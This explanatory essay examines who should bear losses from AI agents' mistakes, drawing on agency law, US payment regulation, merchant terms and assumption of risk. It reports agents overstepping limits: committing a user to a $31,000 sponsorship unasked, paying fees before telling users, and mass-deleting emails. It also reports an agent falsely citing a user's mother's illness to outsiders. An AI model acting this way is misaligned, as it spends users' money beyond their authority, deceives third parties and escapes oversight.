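# Who should bear the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake: user reliance and assumed risk

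## What people delegate to AI agents and what can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out a task over several steps without a person choosing each step. People and businesses now use agents to shop, book travel, answer email, negotiate and change software. Some of these tasks end in a loss, and companies, legislators and legal scholars disagree about whether the person who delegated the task, the company that made the agent, or someone else should pay.

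### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, for him at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent looked up people with a connection to the event, texted them, and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. It got him the slot, but it also agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

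Heyneman did not have the money. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend. The New York Times reported this in March 2026, and The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints its article.

The agent was Tasklet, a product of the San Francisco company Shortwave. The Times reported that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions, but Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Much depends on the wording of the prompt, which neither article quotes. "Spend nothing without asking me" would have set a clear limit, whereas "Get me on a stage, and keep it cheap" would have left the agent to weigh one wish against the other. Lee added that his company does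 not yet recommend agents for shopping, though Heyneman had asked for a speaking slot and may not have thought of it as a purchase.

### From one instruction to many actions

With an ordinary chatbot, the user reads the answer and decides what to do with it, such as whether to send an email it drafted. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), an article on liability for agents, contrasts this with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent breaks the instruction into smaller goals, picks a tool for each (a web search, a messaging account, a payment form), runs the tool, reads the result, revises its plan and repeats the process. Each action depends on what the previous one returned, so neither the user nor the company behind the agent can list the actions in advance.

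A single request can lead an agent to take a very large number of actions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked six agents to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline for claims had passed (*How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?*, 2026). The agents could read the live web, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message and simulated the replies. The agent running on the model Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days. Fifty were addressed to the office of a member of parliament, 18 to local councillors, three to the Department for Transport, one to the press, and the other 115 to companies, ombudsmen and consumer groups.

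The user sees few of these actions, partly because people delegate so that they don't have to watch. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act without approval. They built a simulated world of shops, clinics and landlords and set traps in it, such as a request that suggested sending an email but didn't authorise it. The agents could ask a simulated user questions. Three general-purpose models with only basic instructions avoided violations in 59% to 75% of the trap runs. The researchers then read each violation that the graders had flagged and found clear harms in 9% to 19% of runs, depending on the model (34 of 175, 15 of 174 and 27 of 169).

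Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo, which sells a competing assistant that came out best in the test, and they designed the traps to tempt agents into overstepping. The rates they report therefore don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The transcripts are more informative, because they show that the basic agent reported extra charges truthfully but only after committing the user's money. When a booking or a return brought a new fee, the agent agreed to it and told the user afterwards. When shipping pushed an order over budget, it paid and then mentioned the excess. On average, the simulated user answered at most one question from these agents for every two trap runs.

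Developers can add a confirmation step, which requires the agent to describe an action and get the user's approval before taking it. Lee told the Times that a bot might draft any number of emails, so long as it cannot send one without checking first. How well this protects the user depends largely on which actions require confirmation. In the Davos case, the costly act was a promise made in a conversation, so a confirmation step that covered only card payments would not have stopped it.

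### The parties and the losses

One mistake can involve several parties. The user is the person or business that gives the agent the task. The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent, such as Shortwave, which made Tasklet. A deployer is a business that offers its own customers an agent running on someone else's model, as a travel site might with a booking assistant. The outsider is whoever the agent deals with, often a merchant. In the Davos case, it was the event's organisers.

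Payments usually go through a bank or card network, which may take on part of the risk by contract. CBS News reported that American Express has announced protection for eligible cardholders against charges that result from an agent's error, if they buy through agents the company has specified. A developer may also earn money from the merchant on a purchase that its agent makes for the user. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent Muse helps them complete a sale.

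The losses fall into four kinds:

- **Money the user loses.** The agent overpays, pays twice, buys the wrong thing or promises a payment. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks that they derived from more than 10 million real requests. In a task about reconciling freight bills, 214 of 531 submissions (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Lawyers call lost money of this sort pure economic loss when it comes with no injury to a person and no damage to property.
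- **Harm to outsiders.** In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had written and published a personal attack after the rejection of its code, a case that Yao discusses. In the refund test, an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother, and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim.
- **Lost data or property.** Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an agent to organise her email, and it began deleting messages by the thousands. The Times article also mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork permanently corrupted a file that it was supposed to edit.
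- **Injury.** Yao constructs a scenario from lawsuits against Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots. Over long conversations, and without any instruction to do so, the system comes to encourage a vulnerable user towards self-harm.

The discussion below mainly covers money that the user loses. Shopping and booking put that money at risk every day. People also disagree most sharply about this loss, because the user who suffers it also gave the instruction.

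### Who owes the outsider, and who ends up paying

A loss caused by an AI agent's mistake raises two legal questions, which people often confuse. The first is attribution, or whether the agent's act is treated as the user's own act towards an outsider. The second is who bears the final loss, which is what a party is left paying after every claim against the others is settled.

The Davos example shows that the person bound by a promise may not be the one who finally bears the loss. Suppose a court attributes the promise to Heyneman. He then owes the organisers 24,000 francs, whoever made the mistake. If he has no claim against Shortwave, he loses the full 24,000 francs, leaving aside whatever the sponsorship was worth to him. If he can recover the whole sum from Shortwave, Shortwave bears the loss, even though the promise still bound him. If they share the loss equally, each loses 12,000 francs.

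Now suppose the court does not attribute the promise to him. The organisers cannot collect the fee from him, and they lose any money they have already spent preparing for a sponsor, unless they have a claim against Shortwave. So a rule that protects the user may move the loss to a merchant who had no part in choosing the agent. A card issuer that refunds a mistaken purchase moves the loss again, without anyone having to decide whether the purchase bound the user.

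Heyneman paid nearly €4,000 to get into an event that the organisers could have kept him out of, so his payment doesn't settle either question. Not all of the money was necessarily a loss, because he did attend. If he would have paid as much for a place from the start, the agent's mistake did him little harm beyond a bad morning. One of several possible answers is Yao's proposal to divide such a loss according to who controlled the step that caused it.

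### How far to rely on an agent

Whether it seems fair for the user to bear a loss often depends on whether they trusted the agent too much. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's work when it is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand.

Suppose an agent makes 100 restaurant bookings, 5 of them wrong, and reviews 100 bills, 40 of them wrongly. A user who accepts everything over-relies on the agent 45 times. A user who rejects everything and redoes the work under-relies on it 155 times and gains nothing from having it. If a user has time to check half of the 200 results, and a check finds every error, splitting the checks evenly between bookings and bills lets about 22 errors through. A user who knows that the agent is worse at bills can check all the bills and no bookings,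 which lets through only 5 errors with the same number of checks.

That knowledge is hard to get. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on ShellBench, passing 62.5% of single attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on only 48.8%. One success is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, even on the same task.

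The pass rates can understate how often agents got the main task right, because a run had to meet every criterion to pass. In a task about choosing a restaurant for a dinner party, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right venue but only 152 passed; most of the others failed solely because they did not name the files they had used. Attempts that did the work correctly but unsafely matter more for liability. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every criterion for correct work, 2,589 (9.9%) still broke a safety requirement, for example by disclosing something private. Some of these are likely to be silent failures, meaning wrong results that look finished and trigger no visible error.

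Agents are also changing quickly, so a user's sense of what they can do goes out of date. Someone who learned a year ago to distrust an agent on paperwork may now rely on it too little. *LifeVal*, OpenAI's own benchmark, has 169 everyday tasks, from finding childcare to government paperwork. Average scores rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). OpenAI's announcement did not include the full task list or the grading method, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores or compare them with ShellBench's.

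### How many people use personal agents

Personal agents reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and on 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Osmonbekov reported that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Purchase volume was so high in the first week that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits. Setup counts can overstate use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it weekly in some way.

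OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to the $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts the user connects. Wallet, a payment feature in ChatGPT, completes purchases only with the user's approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026), but Dots can also sign in to other websites with stored passwords.

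These products need even less instruction before they act. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises an assistant, called a dot, that finds ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never assigned this task and, apart from that approval, gave only a standing permission, perhaps weeks earlier.

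### Five views on who should pay

There are five competing views on who should bear the final loss. The first is that people who hand a task to an agent should bear the loss when it goes badly, because they take the benefit when it goes well. The second is that a user who knew the agent could make mistakes and used it anyway has accepted the danger, a defence that lawyers call assumption of risk. The third is that the companies that sell agents should pay, since they design the products and can spread the cost of mistakes across all their customers. The fourth is that each party should bear a share that matches its control over the step that went wrong. The fifth is that liability should depend on the agent's capability signals, meaning what it told the user about whether it could do, was doing or had done the particular task. The company would pay if those statements were false, and the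 user would pay if they were honest and the user ignored them.

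## The view that people who delegate should bear the losses

People who think users should bear the losses from an agent's mistakes point out that users also keep the gains. If an agent finds a $900 chair for $600, the user saves $300 and isn't expected to share it with the shop. The user also decided to delegate, chose the task and set the limits. On this view, a user who could keep every good purchase and return every bad one would be taking risks with other people's money.

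The user can also reduce the risk with little effort. A prepaid card with $200 on it limits the loss to about $200 whatever the agent does, and approving an order at a confirmation step takes a few seconds. The merchant has no such options. It receives an order from a known account, with a valid card and a delivery address, and cannot see that the user told the agent to spend less. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a discussion at a banking conference, points out that banks, too, may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

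Merchants and banks that had to refund such purchases would have reason to turn agents away. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments an agent authorises.

Refunds also cost careful users money. Suppose a developer has 1,000 users. 900 write clear instructions and lose $10 a year each to their agents' mistakes, while 100 are careless and lose $200 each. The losses total $29,000 a year. If the developer refunds them all and adds the cost to its price, everyone pays an extra $29 a year. Each careful user then pays $19 more than their own losses, each careless user pays $171 less, and nobody has much reason to become more careful. But this assumes that carelessness explains the difference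 in losses. If agents fail at random, however well users instruct them, the $29 works as insurance.

### Contract before tort

Users and developers can also move losses between themselves by agreement. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes the general case for this in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball thinks that contracts divide foreseeable harms between a developer and its customers better than tort law does. (Tort law covers compensation for wrongs, whether or not the two sides have a contract.)

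Ball sketches an arrangement, mainly for commercial use, in which AI systems on both sides would negotiate each contract and price the risk of the particular job. A developer might give a business that automates routine work millions of dollars in coverage beyond its ordinary insurance, but share less risk with a hospital than with a florist. In return, the law would shield the developer from tort claims, and the customer would get a promised payment instead of an uncertain lawsuit.

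The same pricing could work for a small purchase. If an agent has a 1% chance of wasting $700 on a task, covering that loss costs the developer an average of $7 per task, plus the expense of handling claims. Some users would pay for the cover, while others would rather check the order themselves and pay less for the agent.

Ball does not argue that users should bear the losses, and under this system a developer might agree to bear most of them. The argument helps the user-pays side only by answering the complaint that its rule is harsh, since a user who wants protection can buy it. That answer works only if someone sells such protection, and Ball acknowledges that consumers have almost no power to negotiate software terms, which developers use to disclaim all liability. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and that developers would have to publish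 basic facts about how reliable their models are.

A reader commented on the essay that the terms people will accept depend on what the law would give them without a contract. The reader had injured bystanders in mind, but the point also applies to users. If the law leaves a $700 loss with the user by default, a developer loses nothing by not offering to cover it.

### When an agent's act binds the user

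US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes long-standing rules on when one person's act binds another. It gives a merchant three ways to hold a principal (here, the user) to a deal an agent made.

Actual authority covers what the user told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably needs to do to carry out the instruction. An agent told to spend up to $200 has no actual authority to spend $900.

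Apparent authority depends on what the user showed the merchant. If the user linked the agent to a shop account and saved a card there, the shop may reasonably believe that the agent can buy things, and a private $200 limit does not bind a shop that could not have known about it. That belief must rest on the user's conduct, not only on the agent's claim to have authority. In the Davos case, the organisers would need to point to something Sebastian Heyneman himself did, such as letting the agent write from his phone number or email account.

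A user ratifies a deal by approving it afterwards, in words or by conduct, while knowing the important facts. The user has to accept the whole deal, so someone who keeps the $900 chair cannot insist on paying $200. Heyneman told the organisers that he did not have the money, which makes ratification hard to argue. If he had gone on stage as a sponsor without mentioning the fee, the organisers would have had a much better case.

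All three rules assume that the agent can hold authority, but it is doubtful that software can. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. Its 2006 commentary describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On that view, the user is responsible for the purchase just as a company is responsible for an order its stock-control software sends.

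Treating the agent as a tool can be worse for the user than agency law. Under agency law, a deal may not bind the principal if a human agent goes beyond what the merchant could reasonably believe the principal had allowed. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the user would have to rely instead on the law of mistake, which can release someone from a contract if the other side knew or should have known about the error. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, gives the example of an agent that buys 500 apples instead of 5. A grocer might well suspect a mistake if a household placed that order, but no seller would suspect one in an order for a single $900 chair.

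### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A user therefore cannot escape a purchase merely because no human agreed to it.

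Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) recognises contracts made by electronic agents but does not settle who is bound by them. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound," but attribution depends on other law. UETA's official comments lean towards holding the user responsible, on the grounds that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

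Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction because of a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The obvious example is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that has no review page. To cancel, the individual must promptly report the mistake, return the goods as instructed, and not have used or benefited from them. The merchant cannot remove this right by contract.

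An AI agent's overspending fits these conditions badly. The agent, not the individual, made the mistake, and it was working for the user. Most online shops also show a review page before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct errors even if the agent clicks through it. A user might argue that the mistake was their own badly worded instruction, and that the electronic agent belonged to the developer, which offered no confirmation step. To accept this argument, a court would have to explain why a shop that had no part in that exchange should lose the sale.

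Another part of section 10 may be more useful. Two parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one follows it, that party can cancel a transaction containing an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose a shop agrees to check each order from an agent against the user's registered spending limit. If the shop skips the check and accepts a $900 order when the limit is $200, the user has a good argument for cancelling. The arrangement also removes the merchant's main excuse, that it could not see the user's instruction.

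### What Target and Wells Fargo ask users to accept

Merchants can write into their own terms that an agent's actions count as the user's, without waiting for courts to decide the question. The American retailer Target did so in its *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March 2026. The provision covers only agents that both the user and Target have approved. The user authorises such an agent to sign in, place orders and start returns, "subject to any limits you approve." Target treats the agent's actions as the user's when they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions."

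A later sentence has no such limit and counts purchases and other actions "taken by an Agentic Commerce Agent that you have authorized" as transactions the user authorised. If "that you have authorized" describes the agent, Target is claiming that every purchase by an approved agent binds the user. If it describes the purchases, the sentence adds almost nothing. Under the still broader section on accounts, the user accepts responsibility for all activity under the account, including when using an agent.

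Target also promises to judge disputes by the permissions in force at the time, the account's protections, evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. Press accounts often omit this promise. It would have little point if every purchase by an approved agent automatically bound the user, so it supports the narrower reading of the terms. Courts tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

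Where the user sets the limit could therefore decide a dispute. If the user approved a $200 limit in the permissions that connect the agent to Target, a $900 order falls outside them. If the user only typed "spend up to $200" into a chat with the agent, Target's records might show a general permission to place orders. The user must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorized. Target accepts no responsibility for the agent's conduct and does not guarantee that the agent will act as the user intends.

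Banks have begun to write similar terms. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from 24 November it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. According to the new section, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), the bank does not check what agents do, even when an attacker has manipulated one, and customers who withdraw an agent's access must keep evidence that they did so.

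The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes such changes as making customers "fully liable" for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. That overstates Wells Fargo's liability terms, which, as Faisal points out, apply "subject to applicable law or regulation." The approach is also not entirely new, since the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made the customer responsible for transactions by people given access to the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend."

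### A $900 purchase on a $200 instruction

Federal law limits how much a US consumer can lose to unauthorised payments. Suppose a user connects an agent to a means of payment and tells it to spend up to $200 on a chair, but it buys one for $900. Whether such overspending counts as unauthorised depends on how the agent paid.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers payments from a bank account or debit card. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer started, without actual authority and without any benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of reaching the account (an "access device"), until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary uses the example of a relative or colleague who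 exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer fully liable. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, which seems to give the user a claim, but the exclusion may defeat that claim if the user gave the agent an access device.

The user therefore cannot recover any of the $900 from the bank. If a thief had stolen the card and spent the same amount, the user would lose no more than $50 if they reported the theft within two business days of learning of it, and the bank would bear the rest. If the user reported it later, their share could rise to $500, and there is no limit on their liability for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the problem.

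**If the agent paid with a credit card**, Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, caps the user's loss from unauthorised use at $50. The cap can apply even if the cardholder gave the card to the person who used it. But the use is authorised if that person had actual, implied or apparent authority under state law. This test of authority is broader than Regulation E's, because an agent that ignored its instructions can still have apparent authority. The outcome therefore depends on what the shop could see. If it saw only a saved card and an ordinary order, a court may well find apparent authority, in which case the user owes $900. If it had received a record of the $200 limit, the user has a strong case for paying at most $50.

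An Alabama appeals court dealt with a similar overspend in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin had lent a credit card to a business associate with permission to charge up to $500, and the associate ran up about $5,300. The court held that the $50 cap did not protect Martin because he had voluntarily handed over the card. A court following this reasoning would probably treat the owner of an overspending AI agent the same way.

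A user who paid by credit card can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, according to Tang (2026) in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note from the law firm Goodwin Procter. The shop delivered the chair that the agent ordered, so the user would do better to refuse delivery. If the dispute succeeds, the user pays nothing for the chair, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Tang warns merchants that buyers who simply dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to try this. A dispute will not help someone who keeps the chair and then complains about its quality.

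If an agent pays from a business account, Regulation E does not protect the business. Tang explains that commercial payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form. If the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised. The business then loses the full $900 unless it can recover from the seller or the developer. Someone who uses an agent for a small company, as Heyneman does, may have less protection than they would when buying a sofa for themselves.

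The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks also promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, which goes beyond federal law. This promise does not help if the agent's purchase counts as authorised, and American Express covers agent errors under a separate promise. Agents may also move payments off the card networks. Some technology companies are building cheaper ways to pay, for example with cryptocurrency, and an agent that looks for the lowest price could choose one that lacks these protections without the user noticing.

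### What US law leaves unsettled

Tang regards the dispute between a user and a bank as largely settled, because a user who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows unless the user told the bank that access had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain, and asks whether connecting an agent to an account amounts to giving someone an access device and whether an agent has authority to use a credit card at all.

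Part of the doubt is whether software counts as a "person." Under Regulation E, the answer may change little, because the user would lose against the bank either way. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the transfer, so the protection for transfers started by someone else doesn't apply. If the developer, which as a company is legally a person, made the transfer through its agent, the exclusion for people who received an access device probably applies. The answer matters more under Regulation Z, where the user could argue that the developer, if treated as the person who used the card, lacked apparent authority.

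Attacks are harder to classify. Regulation E protects a consumer when a thief obtains the access device by fraud or robbery and then makes a transfer. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can trick the user's own agent into sending the money. The attacker never holds the access device, which the user gave to the agent. Wells Fargo's terms place this loss on the customer, but a bank cannot contract out of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's consumer protections. A court would first have to decide whether the Act covers the transfer.

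Federal guidance had not filled these gaps by late 2026. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* cites lawyers who expect that using agents in payments will test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Regulators were reportedly examining in December whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

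### The claim against the developer

One objection is that a user who is bound to the merchant may still recover the loss from someone else, as in the Davos example. If a human assistant with $200 to spend spends $900, the shop may be able to hold the employer to the purchase. But the same law lets the employer claim the loss from the assistant, who had a duty to follow instructions. An AI agent has no money and owes no duties, so the user's only comparable claim is against the developer.

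Tang finds that the payment statutes leave this claim open and that courts will have to decide each case on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The hard disputes will be about conditions nobody mentioned. In Tang's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the next plane. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the developer could reply that the user never set a minimum connection time. Asking the user to approve the terms of every purchase would prevent many such disputes but make the agent less attractive.

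Records may help the user. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep the details of each transaction. If the record shows a $200 limit and a $900 purchase, the user has good evidence for a breach-of-contract claim against the company. Following Visa's rules does not protect the company from such a claim.

Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that consumers could pursue many small claims against agent providers, because of legal costs and arbitration clauses that bar group lawsuits. A lawyer's fee could easily exceed a $700 overspend. When losses are small, a rule that binds the user to the merchant will therefore often leave the user with the loss, even though it doesn't bar a claim against the developer.

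The case for protecting merchants survives this objection, but it does not extend to developers. The merchant deserves protection because it could not see the instruction and did not choose the agent. Neither reason applies to the developer, which designed the agent and whose system received the instruction. The developer also benefits, through subscriptions and sometimes through fees from merchants. To argue that the user should bear the loss rather than the developer, supporters have to rely on the user's control over the task and on the contract between user and developer. Control is a good reason when the user wrote a careless instruction, but a poor one when the agent ignored a clear limit such as "spend no more than $200".

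### The expectation of loyalty

Calling software an "agent" may also mislead its users. Human agents owe their principals loyalty, obedience, care, confidentiality and disclosure. For example, the Consumer Bankers Association notes that an estate agent who works for a homebuyer but is paid by someone else must tell the buyer, and in most US states needs the buyer's consent to continue. If AI agents fall outside agency law, a developer may be free to let its software favour merchants that pay for sales. The user would then bear a principal's burdens without a principal's protections.

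Under Target's terms, the user authorises the agent "to act on your behalf," which is the language of agency, and the agent's purchases become the user's own. The terms do not oblige the agent or its developer to put the user's interests first. Target says the agent's own terms may also apply, so any promise of loyalty would have to come from the developer.

Supporters could drop the word "agent" and argue instead that people are responsible for the tools they use. That would be more consistent, but companies would still describe these products to users as assistants that act for them. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that people at the symposium saw a possible claim under US law on deceptive business practices if an agent says it works for the consumer but conceals its ties to someone else. One participant proposed banning payments that steer an agent towards particular merchants,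 as US law already bans kickbacks for referrals in mortgage-related services.

A hidden payment also weakens the argument that users should bear the losses because they take the gains. Suppose the agent chose the $900 chair because the shop pays the agent's developer a 10% commission. The developer gains $90 from the sale, and the user has a chair that cost $700 more than they wanted to spend.

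## The view that a warned user has accepted the risk

If an agent spends $900 on a chair despite a $200 limit, the developer can answer the user's claim by pointing to its warning that the agent can make mistakes. The developer can also argue that the user could have bought the chair in person but chose the convenience of using an agent.

The legal version of this argument is assumption of risk. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), an influential summary of American law, anyone who voluntarily assumes a risk cannot recover for the harm, even if the defendant was negligent or reckless. The defence matters most when the developer was careless, because a careful developer has little need of it against a negligence claim, where the user must first prove carelessness.

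### The three forms of the defence

A user assumes a risk expressly by agreeing to it, for example by signing a waiver or accepting terms that remove the right to sue. At least 46 US states allowed such waivers in early 2022, according to Stein's law review article *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which defends a reformed version of the assumption-of-risk doctrine.

Courts can also infer acceptance from what a person does. Under primary assumption of risk, the defendant owes no duty to protect people from dangers that are part of the activity, such as being tackled in football. A defendant who owes no duty cannot be negligent, so the injured person recovers nothing.

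Secondary assumption of risk applies when the defendant was negligent and the injured person saw the danger and went ahead anyway. A casebook on Open Casebook gives the example of a passenger who gets into a taxi that is visibly falling apart. This defense once defeated the passenger's entire claim, but more than half the states now treat it as part of comparative fault, which divides the loss according to blame. A passenger who loses $10,000 and is 30% at fault would get $7,000 instead of nothing.

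By Stein's count, eleven jurisdictions keep the assumption of risk defence in all its forms, and only Massachusetts and Connecticut have abolished it altogether. Almost all the others still let express and primary assumption of risk defeat a claim.

A company that relies on the user's conduct to show they accepted the risk must prove that the user knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, knew it was dangerous, understood the nature and extent of the danger, and voluntarily went ahead. Most courts ask what the user actually knew, not what a reasonable person would have known. If the user signed a waiver, they look mainly at what it covers.

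### An amusement ride and a football game

James Murphy and his friends watched people tumble on the Flopper, an upward-moving belt at Coney Island, before they tried it themselves. Murphy fell and broke a kneecap. A jury found in his favour, but New York's Court of Appeals overturned the verdict in *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929). Falling over was the whole point of the ride, and Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home." He reasoned that people who join in such a sport accept its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary."

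Under the same opinion, however, visitors do not accept dangers that are "obscure or unobserved," or dangers so serious that people would assume someone had taken precautions against them. Missing padding would have been a hidden defect, but Murphy had not based his claim on it.

Getting an ugly chair from an agent is a little like falling on the Flopper. The Davos sponsorship fits Cardozo's exceptions better, because Sebastian Heyneman could reasonably have assumed that no company would release an agent able to promise $31,000 overnight without asking.

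The Supreme Court of California's *Knight v. Jewett* (1992) arose from a casual game of touch football at a Super Bowl party. Kendra Knight told Michael Jewett not to play so rough. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand, and after three failed operations a surgeon amputated her little finger. She sued and lost. Under the court's lead opinion, players owe each other only a duty not to cause injury intentionally or recklessly, because careless collisions are part of the game and a stricter duty would discourage people from playing hard and change the sport.

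The opinion compares this with skiing. A resort doesn't have to flatten the bumps on its slopes, because skiers come for them, but it must keep its towropes in working order. Some agent errors may be like the bumps, since no developer can yet build an agent that never misreads an ambiguous request. A spending limit that fails to stop a payment is more like a broken towrope, because fixing it would take nothing away from the user, who asked for the limit.

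Delegating an errand also seems unlike playing a sport. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), a bumper-car case that Stein cites, the same court explained that people choose recreation in a way they do not choose work or daily transport. Paying bills and replacing furniture seem closer to daily transport.

### The case for applying the defence to AI

Stein starts from a tension between two parts of the defence. Early users of a new technology are usually eager but seldom understand it, so companies can easily show that these users took part voluntarily but struggle to show that they knew the risk. If courts require little knowledge, almost every injured user loses, but if they require a great deal, almost no AI company can use the defence.

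Stein wants to keep the defence but apply it sparingly. AI may bring benefits on the scale of electricity or railways, and companies that had to pay for every injury might withhold useful products. The usual test also protects people who enjoy the technology's benefits but remain ignorant of dangers that everyone else understands. Allowing a company to use the defence only after it had explained the risks properly would give it a reason to explain them.

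Simons argues in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002) that consent is separate from fault. Suppose a business gives an agent 1,000 small orders, expecting ten to go wrong at a cost of $100 each. Checking every order would cost $5,000, at $5 each, to save $1,000. The business is sensible not to check, so comparative fault would not reduce its claim. Yet it weighed the risk and preferred it to paying for checks, which seems a good reason for it to bear the $1,000 loss. Simons would keep the defence only for narrow cases like this, in which the victim really does prefer the risk.

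Stein bases the reform on informed consent in medicine. Researchers running a clinical trial must disclose the risks, and volunteers must understand them and then be free to refuse. Patients who choose an unusual treatment can lose the right to complain about its known dangers. In *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), for example, a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that a cancer patient had assumed the risk of an unconventional treatment by choosing it over an available conventional one.

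Stein would add two features of this model to the defence. Companies would have to disclose more, and courts would look beyond what the individual user knew. Courts would still judge users with special knowledge or experience by what they actually understood. They would hold everyone else to the standard of a reasonable person, so those users could not avoid the defence through inattention.

For a shopping agent, proper disclosure might mean telling the user how often the agent exceeds a budget, how much it can spend before anyone notices, and which setting makes it ask first. Doctors must also describe reasonable alternatives to the treatment they propose. Stein acknowledges that sellers have no such duty, and nobody expects a company to recommend its competitors, but a developer could easily describe the safer settings in its own product.

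The comparison with medicine supports only part of Stein's argument. In informed-consent cases, courts use the objective test to determine what a reasonable patient would have decided after hearing about the risks. Stein would use it to determine what a reasonable user already knew, which could excuse a company that had explained very little. The test is fair to users only if companies also have the stronger disclosure duty.

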